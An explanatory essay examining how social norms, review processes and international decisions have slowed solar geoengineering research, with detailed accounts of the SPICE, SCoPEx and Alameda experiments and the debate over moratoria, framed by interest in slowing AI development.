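# How Norms and Regulation Have Restrained Geoengineering, Nuclear Power and Human Challenge Trials, and What This Suggests for AI

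## What it means for norms and rules to restrain a technology

Solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials all promise large benefits, but many people have opposed them. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, nuclear power makes electricity by splitting atoms, and a human challenge trial tests a vaccine by deliberately exposing volunteers to a disease. Governments, scientists, voters and ethics committees have slowed or blocked all three, at least in some places. A neutral word for this is restraint. It means not developing or using a technology, or doing so more slowly, even though someone stood to gain from it. People who agree on the facts often disagree about whether a given case of restraint was wise.

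Interest in comparing the three comes largely from people who worry about artificial intelligence. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) objected to the common assumption that the world will inevitably build any sufficiently valuable technology. Her counterexamples included nuclear energy, geoengineering and much medical research. AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, followed it in March 2023 with Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of the three technologies, which his colleague Rick Korzekwa then summarised.

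### The three technologies

Debate about solar geoengineering is mostly about stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. They would have to keep doing so because the effect lasts only months to years. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The risks he lists include shifts in rainfall, damage to the ozone layer from some kinds of particle, and dependence on a technique that would be hard to stop using. He judges these risks much smaller than those of letting the climate warm, but reports that most climate scientists oppose geoengineering.

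A nuclear power plant splits heavy atoms, usually uranium, through controlled fission. The heat boils water, and the steam drives a turbine. Most of the cost is construction, with fuel a small part, so arguments about nuclear economics tend to focus on the overnight construction cost, which is what a plant would cost per kilowatt of capacity if it could be built instantly, without interest. Reactors emit no carbon dioxide or soot while running, but they produce long-lived radioactive waste, occasionally have major accidents, and use technology that overlaps with that of nuclear weapons.

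In the last stage of an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, they instead expose consenting volunteers to the pathogen under medical supervision. This requires far fewer people and, according to AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023), takes about two months. But researchers typically need 12 to 18 months beforehand to grow the pathogen to a medical standard, find a dose that causes only mild illness and set up isolation units. An ethics review board (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) also has to approve the study before it starts. Because a challenge trial tests other products, most of its value lies in the time it saves.

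### Norms, and what is easily mistaken for them

People use the word "norm" for habits, laws, moral convictions and whatever most of their neighbours happen to do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), keeps it for informal rules that people follow because of what they expect from one another. Her opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, has the formal version. Take a rule of behaviour R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P

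- knows that R exists and applies in situations of type S, and
- prefers to conform to R in those situations, on condition that enough others conform and that enough others expect them to conform, perhaps with the threat of punishment or the hope of reward.

A norm restrains people only if their preference for following it depends on what others do and approve of. A scientist who avoids a research topic because she thinks it wrong, whatever her colleagues do, is acting on a moral conviction. If she would take up the topic on learning that respected colleagues were publishing on it and nobody minded, then a norm was holding her back.

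Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the other player nothing. Someone who cares only about her own payoff will defect whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A norm follower ranks the outcomes differently. She likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and being cheated least. Her best move therefore depends on what she expects the other player to do. Two such players have two stable outcomes, both cooperating or both defecting. If cooperating means leaving a technology alone, two laboratories might do so for decades even though either would profit from going ahead by itself. Because each laboratory's restraint depends on what it expects of the other,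 one visible defection could end the arrangement quite quickly.

Public opinion, by contrast, is what people think of a technology, and it can differ from a norm. Bicchieri imagines a country where many people condemn bribery and the law forbids it, but officials take bribes anyway because everyone tolerates it. The opposite also happens when most people privately dislike a rule but all of them obey it because each thinks the others believe in it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. So a poll in which most respondents oppose nuclear power does not establish that there is a norm against it, let alone that such a norm stopped anyone from building a reactor.

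A regulation is a written rule that a body with legal authority issues and backs with formal penalties. People enforce norms through gossip, censure and ostracism, and sometimes don't enforce them at all. The two often work together, as when regulation sets the rules and a norm of obeying regulators leads people to follow them. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Korzekwa imagines the drug company Pfizer infecting volunteers with COVID-19 in defiance of American regulators and medical ethics. He guesses that, beyond any fines, the firm would have lost its standing in medicine and possibly ceased to exist.

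A technology may also go unbuilt simply because it would be unprofitable, as with Grace's example of a machine for spreading caviar on roads. Real cases are harder because rules can themselves make a technology unprofitable, as critics say American regulation did to nuclear power. Regulation and unprofitability may then both explain why the technology was not built. Bicchieri points out that where a norm forbids something, observers usually do not see anyone doing it, and they cannot tell from the absence alone whether the norm is responsible. They have to find out what people believed and expected.

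### Moratoria, bans, and what they stop

A moratorium is a temporary prohibition that ends when stated conditions are met, while a ban has no planned end. Grace mentions the early researchers on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), who organised a moratorium on their own work and then moved to guidelines that still ruled out certain experiments. Austria's prohibition of nuclear power is a ban. Heninger's nuclear case study for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), describes the United States as having almost a "de facto moratorium" on new reactors. That stretches the term, since his complaint is about rules that made building too expensive, and nobody named conditions for lifting a halt.

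The distinction can wear thin. Legislators can repeal a ban, and a moratorium lasts indefinitely if nobody can meet its conditions. Korzekwa sees a trap of this sort in solar geoengineering: one objection to experiments is that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, and the evidence is missing because opponents have blocked the research. (How much small experiments could reveal about a global intervention is itself a matter of dispute.)

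It also matters whether a rule stops development, meaning research, testing and improvement, or deployment, meaning use. For geoengineering, Heninger separates published papers, outdoor experiments and implementation, and argues that stopping an earlier stage stops the later ones. But deployment also affects development. Korzekwa notes that for many technologies, cost falls with the total amount produced according to a power law. If the first unit costs *C* and producers have made *x* units, the next costs about *C* · *x*^(−*b*), so every doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about a fifth. A country that stops building reactors would therefore also stop learning how to build them cheaply, and the high price would become another reason not to build them.

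### Two collections of cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* examines when concerns about harms that would not fall directly on the decision-maker prevail over large, concrete incentives to pursue a technology. These concerns include ethical scruples and risks to people who have no recourse. A "resisted technological temptation" is a case where such concerns prevailed. The definition presumably also covers a company that obeys a norm to protect itself from disgrace, since the disapproval it fears began with concern for others.

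For *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, researchers at AI Impacts selected cases informally. They looked for possible cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, chose a promising one, and worked through a standard set of questions about it. The paper gives the results in powers of ten (10⁹ is a billion and 10¹² is a trillion).

| Technology | Key actors | Value forgone | Dates of resistance |
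|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Global organisations, large countries | $10¹²–10¹³ a year by mid-century | From 1974 (first proposal) or 2006 (end of a taboo on publishing about it) |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $10⁹–10¹⁰ and 10³–10⁴ lives a year | From 1964 (cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay, California), 1987 (Italian referendum) or 2011 (German decision to close its reactors) |
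| Challenge trials | Drug companies, IRBs | $10¹²–10¹³ and 10⁵–10⁶ lives, for COVID-19 | From 1974 (US National Research Act) |

Every row lists the resistance as lasting "to present", which on this page means October 2023. The amounts are rough and measure different things. The geoengineering figure is a yearly benefit that would arrive decades from now, the nuclear figure is a yearly loss in particular countries, and the COVID-19 figure is a one-time loss in a single emergency. The resistance was also incomplete. Researchers have run challenge trials for dozens of diseases, and France gets most of its electricity from reactors. AI Impacts also lists candidates it has not investigated, including fracking, genetically modified crops and the genetic engineering of humans.

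Matthijs Maas, who worked on AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compiled a much broader list of technologies that someone delayed, abandoned or never built. It had about 160 candidates, though he cautioned that many needed much further analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives a sample. Some entries are deliberate decisions, such as the American, British and Soviet abandonment of radiological weapons. Others have little to do with moral concerns. Soviet officials cancelled an early computer network, and for five thousand years no weaver seems to have thought of the flying shuttle. Concern about harm to others is therefore only one of many reasons a technology can go unused.

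### Two tests for every case

Before a case can count as evidence that a norm or rule restrained a technology, it has to pass two tests.

**Would people have used the technology without the norm or rule?** Maas's list includes electric cars, which once rivalled petrol cars in the United States, because buyers supposedly came to see petrol cars as more masculine. The short range of electric cars, whose batteries stored little energy at the time, seems at least as good an explanation. The answer can also differ between research and deployment. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed solar geoengineering, since it works fast and the damage from warming is not yet very high, but he thinks the shortage of research needs explaining. Where a rule only caused delay, its effect is how much later the technology arrived because of it.

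**Did the actor who held back stand to gain?** This depends on value capture, the share of a technology's benefit that goes to whoever decides whether to use it. If an actor had little to gain, its restraint is weak evidence of how strong a temptation a norm can overcome. Korzekwa calls uncertainty on this point the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. The trillions in the geoengineering row are benefits to the whole world. Heninger estimates that a single large country would gain a net of around $10 billion a year, a hundred to a thousand times less. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would come as cleaner air, which utilities can't charge for. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have earned billions more by finishing their vaccines two months sooner, but Korzekwa is unsure, because demand for the vaccines was not changing that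 fast. The review boards that could block a trial would have gained almost nothing in either case.

### Why the cases cannot show how often restraint works

AI Impacts looked specifically for technologies that people had resisted, so its case studies don't show how often resistance succeeds. The three successes could have come from four attempts or three hundred. It is also hard to tell what caused them. If several successes involved a small, prestigious scientific community, that would suggest such communities help restrain a technology, but they may be just as common in failures that nobody wrote up.

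Some attempts to restrain a technology have failed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, cites England's inability to meaningfully slow the spread of its industrial technologies to other countries. The parallel is imperfect, since keeping an invention from foreigners differs from giving it up, but the case still counts as an attempt to hold back a lucrative technology.

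Maas argues that people more often underestimate restraint than overestimate it. Weapons that were built are famous, while those that were never built are little known, and historians may mistake a decision not to build a weapon for a discovery that it would never have worked. He may well be right. Either error could be corrected by listing attempts regardless of how they ended. One of his examples comes close to such a list. States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most were abandoned. This gives a proportion that includes the failures of restraint, but it does not show how many governments stopped because of a norm and how many because of cost or domestic politics.

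Even one hand-picked case is enough to refute the claim that valuable technologies always get built, if it passes both tests. Nuclear power also lets us compare countries that went ahead with countries that held back, since both had access to much the same reactors.

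## Outdoor solar geoengineering experiments stopped by opposition

No country has deployed solar geoengineering, and researchers have seldom tested it outside laboratories and computer models. For decades they also wrote little about it. In *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering* (2014), Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues searched a large database of journals through the end of 2013 and found only 16 publications on solar geoengineering from 1990 to 2007, less than one a year.

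### The taboo on publishing

In SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026), a collection of recollections, Govindasamy Bala, who began simulating a dimmed sun with his colleague Ken Caldeira in 1999, recalls that even talking about geoengineering was taboo at the time. Mark Lawrence, an atmospheric scientist, writes that many people in the field had the same sense. A common worry was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when something protects you from the consequences. If politicians believed that a cheap spray could cool the planet, they might try less hard to cut emissions.

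Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on the ozone layer, challenged the taboo in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen 2006), published in the journal *Climatic Change*. Sulphur from burning fossil fuels damages people's health, but it also forms particles that reflect sunlight, so cleaning the air makes warming worse. Crutzen argued that a much smaller amount of sulphur could replace the lost cooling if it went into the stratosphere, where particles last a year or two instead of a week. He estimated that this would take 1 to 2 million tonnes of sulphur a year and cost $25 billion to $50 billion, well above the figure AI Impacts uses. He much preferred cutting emissions, but he thought governments were failing at it, and wrote that research on the alternative "should not be tabooed". He wanted modelling first, then small tests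 in the atmosphere if the results justified them.

AI Impacts describes Crutzen as an editor of *Climatic Change*, but this seems to be a mistake. The Max Planck Institute for Chemistry's *Vita* (2022) has a long list of his editorial posts, which includes the similarly named *Climate Dynamics* but not *Climatic Change*. The confusion may come from the journal's heading for his article, "An Editorial Essay". The decision to publish was therefore the editors', not Crutzen's own, and they printed the essay alongside six critical commentaries. His reputation probably helped. The climatologist Stephen Schneider said of the essay that "the messenger was the message", according to UC San Diego's *Geoengineering Plans Must Account for Ecosystem Impacts*.

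Publications on solar geoengineering then rose to 15 in 2008 and 49 in 2013, according to Oldham and colleagues. AI Impacts reports more than 50 geoengineering papers a year by 2009. That is too many for solar geoengineering alone, so the figure presumably includes papers on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Carbon dioxide removal also accounts for most of the jump in climate engineering publications overall, from 21 in 2007 to 72 in 2008.

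It is uncertain how much of this growth was due to Crutzen. Ina Möller, a political scientist who also contributed to the SRM360 collection, notes that American government advisers had discussed reflecting sunlight in 1965, 1983 and 1992, and that research and defence bodies were already holding workshops in 2003 and 2004. She suspects that these mattered at least as much as Crutzen's essay, and that a Nobel laureate is just a convenient figurehead. Bala and Caldeira had also published their simulations in 2000, so the taboo did not prevent all research, and some scientists may have stayed away because the subject looked far-fetched. But several people who were there say they felt the taboo, and the sequence fits Bicchieri's account of norms, in which a prominent person who openly breaks a norm can change what everybody else expects.

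### SPICE: a hose and some water

The British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) tried to take the next step. Three public research councils funded it, and scientists from Bristol, Cambridge and Oxford did most of the work, largely indoors. For the outdoor part, the team planned to pump about 150 litres of water up a one-kilometre hose hanging from a tethered balloon above a disused airfield in Norfolk, and release it as a mist. A working system would need a hose about twenty kilometres long, and the engineers wanted to know how a short one behaved in the wind. They did not plan to release any reflective particles.

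The councils put a "stage gate" in front of the test. This is a device from product development, in which a project can't enter its next phase until reviewers let it through. In June 2011 an independent panel asked whether the team had

- identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level,
- complied with the relevant regulations,
- explained the nature and purpose of the project clearly,
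- described its possible future uses and impacts, with a way of reviewing them as knowledge changed, and
- found ways to understand what the public and other interested groups thought.

The panel was satisfied on the first two points, which are about the test itself. It wanted more work on the other three, which are about what the test might lead to and who had a say in it. A test using 150 litres of water could fail on those three points as easily as one using a tonne of sulphur.

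In September 2011 the councils postponed the flight. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that opposes geoengineering, and more than fifty other groups asked the government to cancel it because they saw the hose as the first step towards deployment. The project's leader, the Bristol volcanologist Matthew Watson, called off the flight in May 2012, citing the lack of agreed rules for such experiments and a possible conflict of interest, as two people connected with the project had applied for a patent on similar technology. The indoor research continued.

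The scientist in charge cancelled the test, and the patent makes it hard to give campaigners all the credit. But without the stage gate, the balloon would probably have flown in the autumn of 2011, before the patent became a problem and before the other objections had time to take effect.

### SCoPEx: ten years without a flight

Researchers at Harvard proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, in 2014. A balloon with propellers would have released a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, about twenty kilometres up, then flown back through the plume to measure how the particles spread and changed the chemistry of the air. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, notes that an ordinary plane flight releases more material than this. The results would have gone into models of the stratosphere,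 because there is little data on particles other than sulphates.

The team openly called the project a solar geoengineering experiment. According to Talati, no research group had done that before, so in 2019 Harvard set up an independent committee, which included her, to advise on safety, law and public engagement.

In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon platform near Kiruna in northern Sweden, without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sami people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected because nobody had consulted the Sami. They also thought the technology the flight was meant to advance could have catastrophic consequences and would distract from cutting emissions. The Sami had no formal veto, but Harvard's committee recommended holding off until the team had talked to people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned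 company that ran the launch site, withdrew.

The researchers considered moving to the United States, but Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without flying the balloon. Frank Keutsch, the chemist who led it, said he wanted to pursue other research. This doesn't show that opponents stopped the project, but three years of delay probably made it less attractive. The committee concluded that designing new oversight for each experiment was extremely difficult, and called for shared rules that funders, universities and civil society could apply.

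### Alameda: sea salt from an aircraft carrier

Marine cloud brightening is a different method, in which machines spray very fine sea-salt particles into low clouds over the ocean. The particles make the cloud water condense into more and smaller droplets, which reflect more sunlight. In April 2024 a team from the University of Washington, with support from the non-profit SilverLining, began spraying salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that serves as a museum in Alameda, California. The team wanted to test whether its sprayer made particles of the right size and how these dispersed over water, and was not trying to brighten any clouds. It planned to use less than 100 tons of salt a year.

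The organisers had checked that they were complying with the law but had no formal process for consulting the public. According to Talati, it became clear only after the experiment had reached the news that local officials and residents had not known its full scope. The city, which is the museum's landlord, told the team to stop while consultants looked into the health risks. The consultants found no harm to people or the environment, but in June the city council refused to let the spraying resume. Its stated reason was mostly how the team had behaved, and members complained about secrecy and a loss of trust.

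Talati thinks both cases show the need to involve the public early. This is plausible for Alameda, where the council might have been friendlier if someone had asked it first. The Harvard case is harder for her argument to explain, because that team announced its purpose years ahead and submitted to a committee, yet its experiment was still stopped. She would reply that the committee came late and the Sami were not consulted at all. But she also reports that some scientists are now wondering whether to be less open about their work. Being less open is rational if openness mainly gives opponents more time to organise, though it would also make the distrust worse when people found out.

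### Outdoor work that went ahead

SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments Tracker* lists 14 outdoor projects since 2008, including planned ones, and opponents stopped three of them. The organisers of another, a British balloon project called SATAN, released a few hundred grams of sulphur dioxide in 2022 without announcing it. Private companies have since sent up particles as well. AI Impacts wrote in 2023 that researchers had attempted two stratospheric experiments since 2010 and that neither had happened. This is true of SPICE and SCoPEx, but it makes opposition look more effective than it has been.

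In the earliest case here, a team led by Yuri Izrael, a senior Russian climate scientist and former vice-chair of the United Nations' climate panel, made artificial aerosol from a helicopter and a road vehicle and measured how much sunlight passed through it. They published the results in 2009. The particles were only a few hundred metres up, so the test taught them little about the stratosphere. Doughty, who compared several early field tests, calls its scientific credibility uncertain and says it is unclear how anyone assessed the test beforehand. It went ahead without a stage-gate review or any prior public argument.

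Doughty also discusses E-PEACE, a 2011 American experiment in which scientists released smoke and salt particles off the California coast and observed how the clouds responded. The results were useful for marine cloud brightening, but the scientists presented the experiment as research on clouds and pollution, and it met no comparable resistance.

Australia's tests are the best comparison with Alameda, because they use the same technique and much the same material. The work dates to 2016, according to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. Researchers spray seawater from a barge above the Great Barrier Reef, hoping that brighter clouds will shade and cool the water. Corals that get too hot expel the algae they live on and may die. The Australian government pays for most of the work. Critics say the project is expensive and impractical and distracts from cutting emissions, but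 it was still running in late 2025.

Britain has meanwhile returned to the subject. In 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body launched in 2023, announced a programme of 22 projects by Talati's count, five of them with small outdoor experiments. In one, a balloon is to carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring the dust back down so that scientists can see how it has aged. Others involve spraying seawater, giving cloud droplets an electric charge, and thickening Arctic sea ice. ARIA has an independent oversight committee, which Talati sits on, and requires its teams to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before any outdoor experiment.

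Prominent scientists have criticised ARIA for funding the field at all, but a year after the announcement it had not withdrawn its support. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) reports that in May 2026 ARIA invited applications for grants of £10,000 to £500,000 under another climate programme, with exploratory ideas about solar geoengineering among the eligible topics. The results of a British public dialogue came out the same month. Its 52 participants, who spent more than 17 hours hearing from specialists and debating the subject, supported further research, especially computer modelling, but worried about deployment. The group was too small to represent the country, but its views suggest that hearing the arguments does not lead everyone to the objections raised against SPICE and SCoPEx. In the United States, by contrast, members of Congress cited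 the Alameda test that month in a letter demanding that the government's ocean and atmosphere agency explain its oversight.

### What separated them

Neither the amount of material nor the physical danger explains which tests went ahead. SPICE would have sprayed less than a couple of bathtubs of water, and the Swedish flight would have released nothing. The SPICE panel accepted the safety case, and Alameda's consultants found no harm.

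The label seems to matter more. Harvard announced a geoengineering experiment, whereas E-PEACE was a study of clouds and the Australian project aims to save a reef. The reef project also offers something to people nearby, who could lose a tourist industry and a famous ecosystem. Residents of Alameda and Kiruna had nothing to gain from hosting a test whose benefits, if any, would go to the whole world decades later.

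Whether an experiment goes ahead also depends on who can block it. No national regulator forbade any of the three stopped experiments. Opponents had to persuade only one body whose cooperation the team needed, such as a launch company or a landlord, and these bodies had little reason to take on a controversy for somebody else's research. A government that funds a programme and expects criticism is harder to pressure into stopping it, and Australia and Britain both fit that description. But SPICE also had public money, so government funding is not enough by itself. ARIA may be better protected because its programme was about geoengineering from the start and had oversight in place before the outdoor work began. With so few cases, this is only a guess.

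For at least part of their history, all three teams had money, equipment and a plan, and would have gone ahead if nobody had objected. But they had little to gain, since a researcher who gives up an experiment loses some publications and perhaps a career path. The cases therefore show that opponents can stop a small research project whose backers have little at stake, but they provide little evidence about how a government would respond to the much larger benefits of deployment.

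### No use without evidence, no evidence without experiments

In Korzekwa's view, opponents block the research that could answer their objections. This is part of a larger circle that AI Impacts describes. Large countries won't use solar geoengineering because nobody has measured its risks and effectiveness outdoors. The expert reports that guide public funders reflect climate scientists' opposition and don't recommend outdoor experiments, so funders rarely pay for them. When a team does find money, environmental groups organise against its test. On this account, a fairly small number of people can prevent deployment without having to argue against deployment itself.

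Supporters of research find this perverse, especially as opponents give the same uncertainty as a reason to stop. In *Quarterly review I part 2*, written for a website that campaigns against geoengineering, Chalmin (2022) cites the United Nations' climate panel on large knowledge gaps, possibly devastating side effects and new risks to peace. She concludes that calls to halt both field trials and research are vitally important, whereas a supporter would see the same gaps and risks as topics to research.

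But the circle works only if the forbidden experiments would have supplied the missing evidence, and this is where opponents have their best argument. Crutzen's figures give a sense of the scale. He took the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which put about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5 °C in the following year, and worked out a simple rule:

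*F* ≈ 0.75 · *M*

Here *M* is the sulphur in the stratosphere in millions of tonnes, and *F* is the reduction in the energy reaching the Earth, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre, so offsetting it takes about 5.3 million tonnes of sulphur. If we treat SCoPEx's 2 kilograms of chalk as sulphur for a rough comparison, *M* is 0.000000002 and *F* is about 0.0000000015 watts per square metre. No instrument could detect an effect that small on temperature, let alone on the monsoon.

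Making the test somewhat bigger doesn't solve the problem. The climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues argued in *Science* in 2010 that weather varies so much naturally that detecting the climate's response would take a large intervention lasting about a decade, which would amount to deployment. They also pointed out that when fresh sulphur enters air that already contains droplets, some of it condenses on these instead of forming new ones. The droplets grow, reflect less light for their weight and fall out sooner. Scientists can't observe this properly in clean air, and a cloud of droplets large and lasting enough to test it would not stay in one place.

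Supporters mostly accept this and defend small tests on narrower grounds. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) held that brief, low-intensity experiments would probably be enough to check delivery systems and observe how different materials spread through the stratosphere. They could also improve estimates of how much light the particles reflect, which would help ordinary climate science, since pollution particles are one of its larger uncertainties. Talati adds that field data can correct the models and show what might not work. For example, if chalk destroyed ozone, a test with a few kilograms might be enough to rule it out. Volcanoes can supply some of the large-scale evidence, as Crutzen noted, although an eruption is a single pulse and deployment would last decades.

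I think both sides are right about different parts of the problem, and that the circular relationship AI Impacts describes is weaker than it first appears. If SCoPEx had flown in 2021, governments would know more about chalk particles, but they still wouldn't know what a full programme would do to rainfall in India. A cautious government could refuse to deploy solar geoengineering even if every small experiment had succeeded, so blocking those experiments can't be the whole reason that nobody has deployed it.

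Opponents face a related problem, because a test too small to tell us anything about the climate is also too small to harm it. Their case has to rest on what the test would lead to, as many of them say. Monbiot (2006), in *No Quick Fix*, replied to Crutzen that re-engineering the planet's systems could cause as great a catastrophe as the one it was meant to prevent. That is an objection to deployment, and it applies to testing a hose in Norfolk only if the test makes deployment more likely. Oldham and colleagues describe how that could happen. Researchers build careers and institutions around a technology, early choices become standards, and the work becomes hard to stop. They also cite a dilemma identified by the technology scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easiest to control when people know too little about it to judge how, but by the time they know enough, it may be entrenched.

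The record so far gives the slippery-slope argument only modest support. Izrael's test did not lead to a Russian programme of any size, and E-PEACE did not lead to one in the United States. But scientists who had said almost nothing about the subject began to publish papers and then to propose experiments, and a government agency, ARIA, later funded 22 projects. One of its grants went to the Australian university that leads the spraying over the reef. Worsening climate change could explain much of this progression, even if one step did not cause the next, since it makes people more willing both to fund research and to consider deployment. We can't separate the two explanations because there is no place where research advanced while the climate problem did not.

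## Bans, moratoria and private companies in solar geoengineering

Opponents stopped experiments in Britain, Sweden and California that no national regulator had forbidden. By some accounts, though, more than 190 countries had already banned solar geoengineering in October 2010, when they met in Nagoya, Japan, under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that protects species and ecosystems. *Countries Agree To Ban Geoengineering*, a report in the American chemistry magazine C&EN, described the outcome as a ban.

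### Decision X/33

The countries adopted paragraph 8(w) of Decision X/33, which is quoted in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*. The parties invite governments, "according to national circumstances and priorities", to consider guidance to ensure "that no climate-related geo-engineering activities" that may affect biodiversity take place while the world lacks effective global rules for them. The guidance should apply until there is "an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and governments have properly considered the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks. A footnote defines geoengineering broadly enough to include large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

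There is an exception for small scientific studies, provided that they

- take place in a "controlled setting",
- respect the treaty's principle that a country must not damage the environment beyond its borders,
- are necessary for gathering specific scientific data, and
- follow a thorough assessment of their possible effects on the environment.

The paragraph does not define a controlled setting. A laboratory surely qualifies, but a balloon twenty kilometres up may not. Josh Horton, in SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, reads the exception as covering carefully regulated outdoor experiments. If he is right, the decision would have allowed both SPICE and the Harvard experiment, provided someone had assessed them first.

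People also disagree about whether the paragraph prohibits anything. ETC Group (2024), which campaigned against SPICE, calls it a moratorium and stresses that in 2024 the parties reaffirmed it and urged countries to implement it. *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, calls it a "de-facto moratorium". Horton considers that label misleading. He reads the paragraph as a non-binding request that countries consider a prohibition, and says no country had acted on it by 2025. Hassan, who observed the 2024 talks, likewise writes in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* (2024) that the decision discourages large-scale geoengineering.

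Horton has the stronger legal argument, because inviting a government to consider guidance in light of its own priorities does not forbid it to do anything. The parties seem to have known this. In a 2016 decision, which appears in InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*, they recalled that precaution and existing international law "would still form an incomplete basis for global regulation", and noted that very few of them had reported measures under paragraph 8(w). The United States is not a party to the treaty.

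A text without legal force can still support a norm, and the repeated reaffirmations are some evidence that governments expect one another to hold back. But it is hard to find a case where the decision changed what anyone did. The people who stopped the three experiments gave other reasons. Britain, which is a party, now funds outdoor tests, though these are probably small enough to fall under the exception.

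### A proposal to rule the technology out

Attempts to agree on something firmer have failed. At the 2024 UN Environment Assembly, where UN member states discuss environmental policy, Switzerland led a proposal to set up an expert group on solar geoengineering. According to SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, its backers withdrew it after the African Group and others objected. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the geopolitics of geoengineering, counts two proposed resolutions on the subject, neither of which the Assembly adopted.

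It may seem odd to fight over an expert group, which would not have sprayed anything. But some opponents regard official discussion of the technology as a step towards using it. Wewerinke-Singh, Bruggink, Ruddigkeit and colleagues (2026), in *Precaution Means Non-Use*, credit Pacific island states with preventing a "permissive" resolution. They belong to a campaign, now supported by more than 600 academics, for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. A group of academics first proposed it in 2022. Governments that signed it would make five commitments:

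1. **No public funding to develop the technology.** Private investors could still pay for it.
2. **No outdoor experiments.** This would remove the exception for small studies in Decision X/33, at least for anything outdoors.
3. **No patents.** Companies would find it harder to profit from what they invented.
4. **No deployment, even of technology that others developed.** A government could not leave the work to a company and then buy the finished system.
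5. **No support for making solar geoengineering a policy option in international bodies.** The Swiss proposal would presumably have been a target.

Supporters of restrictions argue mainly that nobody could govern the technology fairly. They say someone would have to choose the planet's temperature and keep the programme running for generations, and the people most exposed to mistakes would have the least say. In May 2026, the UN Environment Programme released a working paper which concluded that solar geoengineering was not "a viable climate response" but still recommended more research. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues object that research can't solve the problem if the main risks are political.

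They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which serious risks can justify a prohibition before full scientific proof of harm. In a 2025 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues argue that this standard requires developers to show that the technology is safe and governable. They say the agreement would not restrict ordinary climate research, and that the treaties against biological and chemical weapons did not hinder biology or chemistry.

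The campaign has had some diplomatic success. Erbach reports that all 54 African countries reaffirmed their support for a non-use agreement in July 2025. But no country had adopted one when Horton wrote that year. Horton objects that the proposal is really a ban. Its proponents said its duration would remain open to political debate, but they gave no conditions for lifting it, and the agreement would centre on a mutual promise not to develop or deploy the technology.

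The commitments make it hard to see how countries could later lift the restrictions. The second commitment would stop developers from testing outdoors whether the technology is safe. If the obstacle is that there is no fair way to govern it, countries would have to create one together, which the fifth commitment discourages. People who think the technology could never be governed won't mind this, just as few people want the treaty on chemical weapons to expire. It is a bigger problem for people who oppose deployment now but might accept it if warming became much worse, because by then governments would have spent decades avoiding the preparations.

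### Moratoria with conditions

In 2023, the Climate Overshoot Commission, a non-governmental body, recommended a narrower moratorium, on anything that risked "significant transboundary harm", meaning harm to other countries or to areas outside any country's control. This would cover deployment and large experiments but could still allow small outdoor ones. Countries could lift the moratorium once there was a strong scientific basis and an adequate system of governance.

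In December 2024, the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors proposed a moratorium on solar geoengineering within the European Union that would end only with a scientific and political consensus. It also proposed a global agreement not to deploy the technology, but gave no conditions for ending that agreement. Both would permit carefully controlled small outdoor experiments. The advisers also recommended reviewing the evidence every five to ten years, which would at least provide a regular opportunity to change the policy.

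All of this is more flexible than the Non-Use Agreement, but "adequate governance" and "political consensus" are vague, and opponents could always claim that they had not been achieved. Horton cites the moratorium on gene therapy that changes inheritable DNA as one that became a ban in practice because the conditions for lifting it were so demanding or unclear. By contrast, scientists began a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and lifted it the next year at a meeting in Asilomar, California, once they judged the risks manageable. They could decide this largely among themselves. A moratorium on changing the climate would probably be much harder to lift, because governments with very different interests would have to agree.

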